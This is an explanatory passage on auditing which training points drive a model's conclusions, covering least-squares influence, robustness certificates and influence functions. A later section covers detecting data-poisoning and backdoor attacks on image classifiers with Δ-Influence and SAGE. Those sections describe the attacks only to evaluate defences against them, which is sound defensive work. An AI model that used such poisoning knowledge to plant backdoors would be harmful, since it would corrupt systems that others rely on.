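A heat map shows which area of an image a network relies on, but not which property of that area it uses. Suppose one hospital treats most of the patients with a lung disease, and its scanner gives every image a slightly grainier texture. A network could recognise the disease by the texture of the lungs, and the heat map would highlight the lungs, where a doctor would also look. To find the problem, the analyst would have to change the texture without changing the anatomy, or test the network on images from another scanner.

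## Tracing an attribution to the training points behind it

A coefficient or a heat map can depend on a handful of training points. Finding them gives an analyst something specific to check, such as a laboratory record or an image. The audit has four steps:

1. Choose the conclusion at stake and express it as a number crossing a threshold. Examples are the sign of a coefficient, the gap between two features' importance scores, or a single prediction.
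2. Estimate how much each training point contributes to that number.
3. Use the estimates to find the smallest set of points whose removal would overturn the conclusion.
4. Refit the model without that set and see whether the conclusion really changes.

Steps 2 and 3 usually rely on approximations, because testing every set takes too long. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, calculate that testing every set of 16 rows out of 16,500 would take more than 10⁴⁶ years if each fit took one second.

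### The influence of one row on a least-squares fit

Ordinary least squares has the simplest formulas. Give each row i a weight wᵢ, where 1 keeps the row and 0 deletes it. The fitted coefficients β̂ then satisfy

Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ'β̂) = 0

Differentiating with respect to wᵢ, with all weights equal to 1, gives the row's influence on the coefficients:

∂β̂/∂wᵢ = (X'X)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ

Here X is the feature table and rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ'β̂ is the residual of row i. Subtracting this influence from β̂ gives a first-order estimate of the coefficients after row i is deleted.

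An exact formula is also available. If d is the change in the coefficients after the deletion, the equations for the remaining rows reduce to

(X'X − xᵢxᵢ')d = −xᵢrᵢ

and the solution is

d = −(X'X)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢ'(X'X)⁻¹xᵢ

The number hᵢ is the row's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1. The exact change is the first-order change divided by 1 − hᵢ, so the approximation is poor when the leverage is high.

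In the eight-row table with one response of −14 at (+1, −1), X'X is 8 times the identity matrix. Least squares gives the coefficients (0, 2), much like the lasso's (0, 1.5). The fitted value for the altered row is −2, so its residual is −12 and its influence is

(1/8) × (1, −1) × (−12) = (−1.5, 1.5)

The row's leverage is 2/8 = 0.25, so the exact change is a third larger than the first-order change.

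| Fit | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| All eight rows | 0 | 2 |
| First-order deletion of the altered row | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact deletion of the altered row | 2 | 0 |

First-order deletion gives the same coefficients as keeping the row and replacing its response with the fitted value, −2. The row therefore still pulls the fit towards −2, although the correct response is 2. An analyst who used this approximation would conclude that x₂ keeps a positive coefficient without the altered row, but the coefficient falls to zero.

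The approximation is even less informative about which features a lasso selects. A small change in a row's weight leaves an excluded feature's coefficient at exactly zero, so the derivative for x₁ in this table is zero. In a first-order audit, x₁ would therefore stay out of the model, but refitting without the altered row brings it back. Checking how rows affect the lasso's selection therefore requires refitting, which is practical for small tables. The cancer panel has 59 rows, so deleting each row in turn takes 59 fits and deleting each pair takes 1,711.

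### How influential rows hide one another

Huang and colleagues tested several approximations on data in which dropping at most 1% of the rows reverses the sign of a slope. In one test, 1,000 points followed a line with a slope of −1, and a single outlier a million units away along both axes pulled the fitted slope to almost +1. But the fitted line passed almost exactly through the outlier, so the outlier's influence score was close to zero, and the first-order method selected an ordinary point to delete instead. The exact formula found the outlier because dividing by 1 − hᵢ makes up for the tiny residual.

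The exact formula for single rows can still fail when bad rows come in groups. Suppose both rows at (+1, −1) in the eight-row table have a response of −6. Least squares again gives (0, 2). The table compares three ways of calculating the effect of removing both rows.

| Method | Coefficients without the two rows |
|---|---|
| Adding the two first-order effects | (1, 1) |
| Adding the two exact single-row effects | (1.33, 0.67) |
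| Deleting both rows and refitting | (2, 0) |

When the formula deletes one bad row, the other is still in the table and holds the fit in place. Statisticians call this masking. The exact formula for deleting a set T and keeping the remaining rows S is

β̂ − β̂_S = (X_S'X_S)⁻¹ Σ xᵢrᵢ, with the sum over the rows in T

The matrix X_S'X_S depends on the whole set of deleted rows, which is why the effects of single rows do not simply add up.

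A greedy search reduces the problem. It deletes the row with the largest exact effect, refits the model, and repeats. In the example, the first deletion gives (0.67, 1.33) and the second gives (2, 0).

In another test by Huang and colleagues, 10 points far from the other 1,000 changed a slope of −0.99 to 0.52. Adding single-row effects, with or without the leverage correction, failed to find a set that reversed the sign, while the greedy search found exactly those 10 points. Of the methods compared, only the greedy search with exact effects passed every test on simulated and real data. But it can fail on data built to defeat it, so finding no such set is less reassuring when a capable adversary may have chosen the rows.

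### Conclusions that depend on less than 1% of the rows

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use influence scores as a general check on whether a conclusion is robust. For a chosen α, they add up the scores of the share α of rows that most strongly support the conclusion. They also report the smallest share whose removal should overturn it. The method requires fitting the original model only once and works for many estimators besides least squares, including maximum likelihood.

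If refitting the model without the chosen rows changes the conclusion, then the conclusion depends on those rows. If it doesn't, removing some other small set of rows might still change the conclusion.

One example is a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in the programme, and researchers later surveyed about 23,700 people. Lottery winners reported better health on all seven measures, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. The table shows four of the measures, with the number of people an analyst would have to drop to reach each result.

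| Outcome | Effect of winning (standard error) | No longer significant | Opposite sign | Significant with opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health good or better | 0.039 (0.008) | 163 (0.70%) | 286 (1.22%) | 422 (1.81%) |
| Health not poor | 0.029 (0.005) | 101 (0.43%) | 156 (0.67%) | 224 (0.96%) |
| Days of good mental health | 0.603 (0.184) | 42 (0.19%) | 124 (0.57%) | 216 (1.00%) |
| Not depressed | 0.023 (0.007) | 43 (0.19%) | 123 (0.53%) | 225 (0.97%) |

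For one count of healthy days, dropping 11 people removed the statistical significance. Refitting confirmed almost every predicted change.

A second example is a trial of small business loans in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. The loans appeared to lower profits by $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, which is not surprising because the original estimate was not significant. The standard error also fell to 3.19, which suggests that this household's profits were extreme. More strikingly, removing 15 households produced a significant gain of $7.03.

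Not every result was this fragile, and some survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the rows.

### Why fragility does not prove that rows are wrong

Broderick and colleagues show that a conclusion can depend on a few rows even when the model is correct and the data contain no outliers. Let Δ be the distance from the estimate to the threshold, and let σ̂ be the noise, defined so that the standard error is σ̂/√n. By the first-order approximation, dropping the most influential share α of the rows overturns the conclusion if

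Δ/σ̂ ≤ T

where T depends on α and on how the influence scores are distributed. It never exceeds √(α(1 − α)). If the scores follow a normal distribution and α is 1%, T is 0.0266.

Dropping the most influential 1% of the rows can therefore move the estimate by 0.0266√n standard errors, which is 2.7 with 10,000 rows and 8.4 with 100,000. A larger sample shrinks the standard error but not the effect of dropping these rows, so a very significant result can still be fragile.

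Outliers make a result more fragile mainly by raising σ̂, but removing them does not guarantee a robust result. In a study of cash payments to poor Mexican families, the original researchers had excluded the highest spenders among the families' better-off neighbours. The neighbours' results were still much more sensitive than the poor families' results, even though the exclusion did not affect the poor families' data.

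The audit also differs from a breakdown point, which concerns arbitrary values that an adversary could insert. Least squares has a breakdown point of only 1/n, but its conclusions on a particular table can still hold after many rows are removed.

### Dropping a few cells from a gene study

Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, applied the audit to measurements of gene activity in individual goblet cells, which produce mucus in the gut, from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis. The type of analysis they audited uses a generalised linear model for counts to test each gene for a difference between the two groups. It then looks for gene sets, groups of genes with a shared function, that are unusually common among the genes that differ.

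Dropping less than 1% of the cells could reverse the result for thousands of genes, changing either the significance or the size of the effect. For hundreds of genes, dropping one cell out of more than 1,000 was enough.

These counts need some care because, with thousands of genes, many will lie close to a threshold by chance. The audit also chooses the worst cells separately for each gene, and no single set of cells reverses thousands of results at once.

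The changes in the gene sets are harder to dismiss, because researchers base their biological interpretation on those sets. Dropping 1% to 2% of the cells could replace at least half of the top ten gene sets, and dropping a single cell could replace two or three. Rankings have no useful derivative, so Shiffman and colleagues used the influence scores of individual genes to guide their search for cells whose removal would change the top ten.

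### Certifying that no small set exists

A search for a small set of influential training points can show that a conclusion is fragile, but it can also miss such a set, so finding none does not show that the conclusion is robust. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found that ruling out such a set was still a major computational problem with three or more features.

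*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) made this possible for much larger regressions. Its algorithm, ACRE, splits the effect of deleting k rows into a first-order part and a correction. The largest possible first-order part is the sum of the k highest influence scores. ACRE then calculates an upper limit on the correction from the sizes of the residuals and the correlations between rows.

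In the eight-row table with the −14, the first-order part of a single deletion's effect can lower the coefficient of x₂ by at most 1.5, and the correction can lower it by at most another 0.5. So no single deletion can lower the coefficient by more than 2. Deleting the altered row lowers it by exactly 2, so no smaller limit would hold for this table.

ACRE gives poor limits when features are categories, such as countries, because deleting every row in a category leaves no data to estimate its coefficient. A second algorithm, OHARE, handles this case. The table shows some of its results for reversing the sign of a coefficient.

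| Conclusion | Rows | Smallest set found | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments and better-off neighbours, one period | 4,543 | 5 (0.11%) | 5 (0.11%) |
| Cash payments and poor families, one period | 10,368 | 555 (5.35%) | 178 (1.72%) |
| Medicaid and health not being poor | 23,361 | 149 (0.64%) | 40 (0.17%) |
| Democracy and the accuracy of reported growth | 3,895 | 110 (2.82%) | 29 (0.74%) |

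The minimum in the first row is exactly five deletions, because four are not enough. In the other rows, the minimum lies between the values in the last two columns.

If at most k rows are contaminated, a certificate for k deletions guarantees that a fit to the clean rows alone would give the same sign, because deleting the contaminated rows is one of the deletions it covers. This holds even if nobody knows which rows are contaminated. The certificate does not account for clean rows that an adversary has removed or for sampling error in the rows that remain.

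All four certified minimums are below 2% of the rows. Toker and colleagues detected mislabelling in 2% of samples in gene data, and at that error rate none of these certificates would rule out a reversal.

The algorithms can handle about 30,000 rows and 1,000 features on one processor core. They need more rows than features, which excludes most gene tables. Rubinstein and Hopkins leave the lasso and logistic regression to future work. They prove that ACRE's bounds are tight when p + k√p is much smaller than n, the features are well-behaved and the noise is Gaussian. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) notes that nobody knows whether the bounds stay tight in other settings, particularly where least squares is fragile.

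### Influence in neural networks

The same idea extends to a network by replacing the residual and feature values with gradients. The influence of a training example on a test example is

∇L(test)' H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

where L is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive score means that giving the training example more weight would lower the loss on the test example.

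The formula is much less reliable for networks than for least squares. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it, and training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum.

A score for a whole training example also does not show which of its features mattered. The least-squares model fitted to the eight-row table has coefficients (0, 2). At the input (1, 1), it correctly predicts 2, but the attribution goes entirely to x₂. This prediction is a sum over training rows and features, in which row i contributes yᵢxᵢⱼ/8 through feature j. The altered row contributes −1.75 through x₁ and +1.75 through x₂, so its total contribution is zero, even though it causes the attribution to go entirely to x₂.

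### Which part of which training image

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, make this kind of split for image classifiers. Their method first finds the training images most relevant to a prediction by measuring the cosine similarity between each training image's loss gradient and the test image's. It then calculates how much a slight change to each pixel of the training image would change this similarity, which produces a heat map on the training image instead of the test image.

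They tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of training and test images. For each pair, they kept only some of the training image's pixels, trained the network on it for one more step, and measured the loss on the test image. Keeping the 20% of pixels with the highest scores lowered the loss by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70%.

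The method can reveal a shortcut that an ordinary heat map of the test image cannot show. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of the sheep images and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often classified sheep without one as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, because the test image had no square. The most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and its heat map highlighted the square.

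A larger experiment used images of dogs, ships and cars. The researchers added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog images used for training, then tested the network on ship images with the same patch. As the share of dog images with the patch increased, the network misclassified more of these ships as dogs, and more of the highest-scoring training pixels fell inside the patch.

This experiment used only five test images at each level, and all of them contained the patch, so an ordinary heat map might have found it too. The sheep example is therefore the main evidence that the method finds signals that aren't in the test image. The method also needs the training images, which the buyer of a trained network may not have.

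Bacha and George preferred gradient similarity to influence functions, which often returned the same unusual or mislabelled training images for many different test images. This repetition makes influence functions worse at explaining a particular prediction, but an analyst looking for bad data may want to see those images.

### Tracing poison from one wrong prediction

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a single test image that the poison has caused the network to misclassify. Scoring the training images by ordinary influence finds many clean images along with the poisoned ones. Δ-Influence instead measures how the scores change when the test image changes:

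1. Calculate every training image's influence on the wrong prediction.
2. Blur, rotate or recolour the test image, pair it with a random label, and calculate the scores again.
3. Repeat step 2 with several different alterations.
4. Flag the training images whose influence drops sharply almost every time.
5. Retrain the network without the flagged images.

The alterations break the link between the test image and the poison, so the poisoned images lose their influence. Clean images show no consistent pattern.

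The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and the similar CIFAR-100. Of the three attacks, one added a faint pattern across the whole image and another added a small patch, and both also changed the labels. The third, Witches' Brew, made faint changes to the images but left the labels correct. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results of Δ-Influence with those of EK-FAC, the standard influence method on which Δ-Influence builds. Recall and precision here refer to poisoned images instead of relevant features.

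| Attack | EK-FAC recall | EK-FAC precision | Δ-Influence recall | Δ-Influence precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Patch | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |

Retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged cut the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset. The next best methods achieved this in three.

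Low precision means most of the flagged images were clean. For the faint pattern, the method removed about 3,800 images to catch 500 poisoned ones. Removing this many clean images reduces accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, but could erase a rare group from a smaller dataset, along with any feature that matters only in that group. Starting from several misclassified images improves precision. With a patch attack on larger photographs, it rose from 49% with one image to 67% with five.

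Witches' Brew gives evidence that an attack can depend on a minority of its poisoned images. Removing the flagged images, which included about 97 of the 500 poisoned ones and more than 2,800 clean ones, stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 403 poisoned images had no effect. Because only the first removal included clean images, the comparison does not prove that the 97 were solely responsible for the attack's success.

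The starting point of the trace also matters. The Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 remained fully effective when Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image.

Retraining from scratch and a form of retraining that takes less computation both preserved accuracy despite the false alarms. Two methods that directly edit the trained network removed the poison but reduced accuracy much more.

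### Cleaning from a few verified examples

An analyst with no misclassified image to start from may still have confirmed a few poisoned training examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples to find the rest. For CIFAR-10, it uses 22 verified images by default, two poisoned and 20 clean (two per class).

Training a detector on 22 images would overfit, so SAGE compares images using a network that the researchers had trained on a separate dataset. For each unverified image i, it calculates

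ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes image i if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5.

The experiments covered three attacks that keep the correct labels and aim to get one chosen test image misclassified, each at three strengths. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials. SAGE cut this to at most 5%. On average it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting while removing no more than 2% of the training data. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. Against one attack, SAGE and a competing defence, EPIC, both cut the attack's success rate to 5%, but EPIC removed about 20,000 images and SAGE about 900.

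SAGE did less well in harder settings. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found about half of the poisoned images and cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10% over 20 trials. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. It also removed several times as many clean images when the verified clean examples were spread unevenly across the classes.

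Finding the two poisoned examples may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this type. If 1% of the images are poisoned, inspectors would need to check about 200 random images to encounter two poisoned ones, and about 1,400 to recognise two at that miss rate. If a misclassified image is available, inspecting the images that Δ-Influence flags would probably be quicker, but neither study tested this combination.

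SAGE also assumes that the verified labels are right and that the remaining poisoned images resemble the known ones. Han and colleagues did not test the effect of mistakes in the verified set or of more varied poisoned images, which an attacker could create.

Both studies measured attack success and accuracy, not feature attributions, so the analyst should compute the attributions again after cleaning.

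### Removing, correcting or reporting

Influence scores show which training points to check first, but a high score does not show that a point is wrong. The decision about each point should depend on evidence from outside the model, such as laboratory records, repeat measurements or the contributor's identity.

Removal is appropriate when such evidence shows that a point is wrong and the right value can't be recovered. Images altered by an attack like Witches' Brew meet this condition because their labels are already correct, so relabelling would not help. It is also appropriate to remove a point that comes from outside the population of interest, provided the analyst defined that population without looking at the results.

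Correcting a wrong value is better than deleting its row when a reliable source gives the right value, because correction keeps the rest of the row. If records show that a laboratory swapped two tissue samples, swapping the diagnoses back keeps both samples in the data. The model's own prediction is not a reliable source. In the eight-row table, replacing −14 with the true response, 2, gives the coefficients (2, 0), but replacing it with the fitted value, −2, gives (1.5, 0.5), so x₂ still appears to matter.

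If the influential points pass every check, or no further check is possible, the analyst should keep them and report the conclusion as fragile. The report should give the result with and without these points, how many there are, and what they have in common. Broderick and colleagues also advise against discarding fragile results, and suggest treating them as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations.

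The refitted result should not replace the original on its own. The audit selected the points because removing them changes the answer, so the usual standard errors no longer apply. The significant gain after dropping 15 Mexican households shows that the trial's conclusion was fragile, but it is not evidence that the loans raised profits.

How serious the fragility is depends on how many bad points the data plausibly contains. If removing five of 4,500 rows can reverse an attribution's sign, and the data source typically has a 2% error rate (about 90 rows), the sign is not a safe basis for choosing a feature. If a certificate shows that reversing the sign would take at least 200 deletions, errors at that rate could not have produced it.
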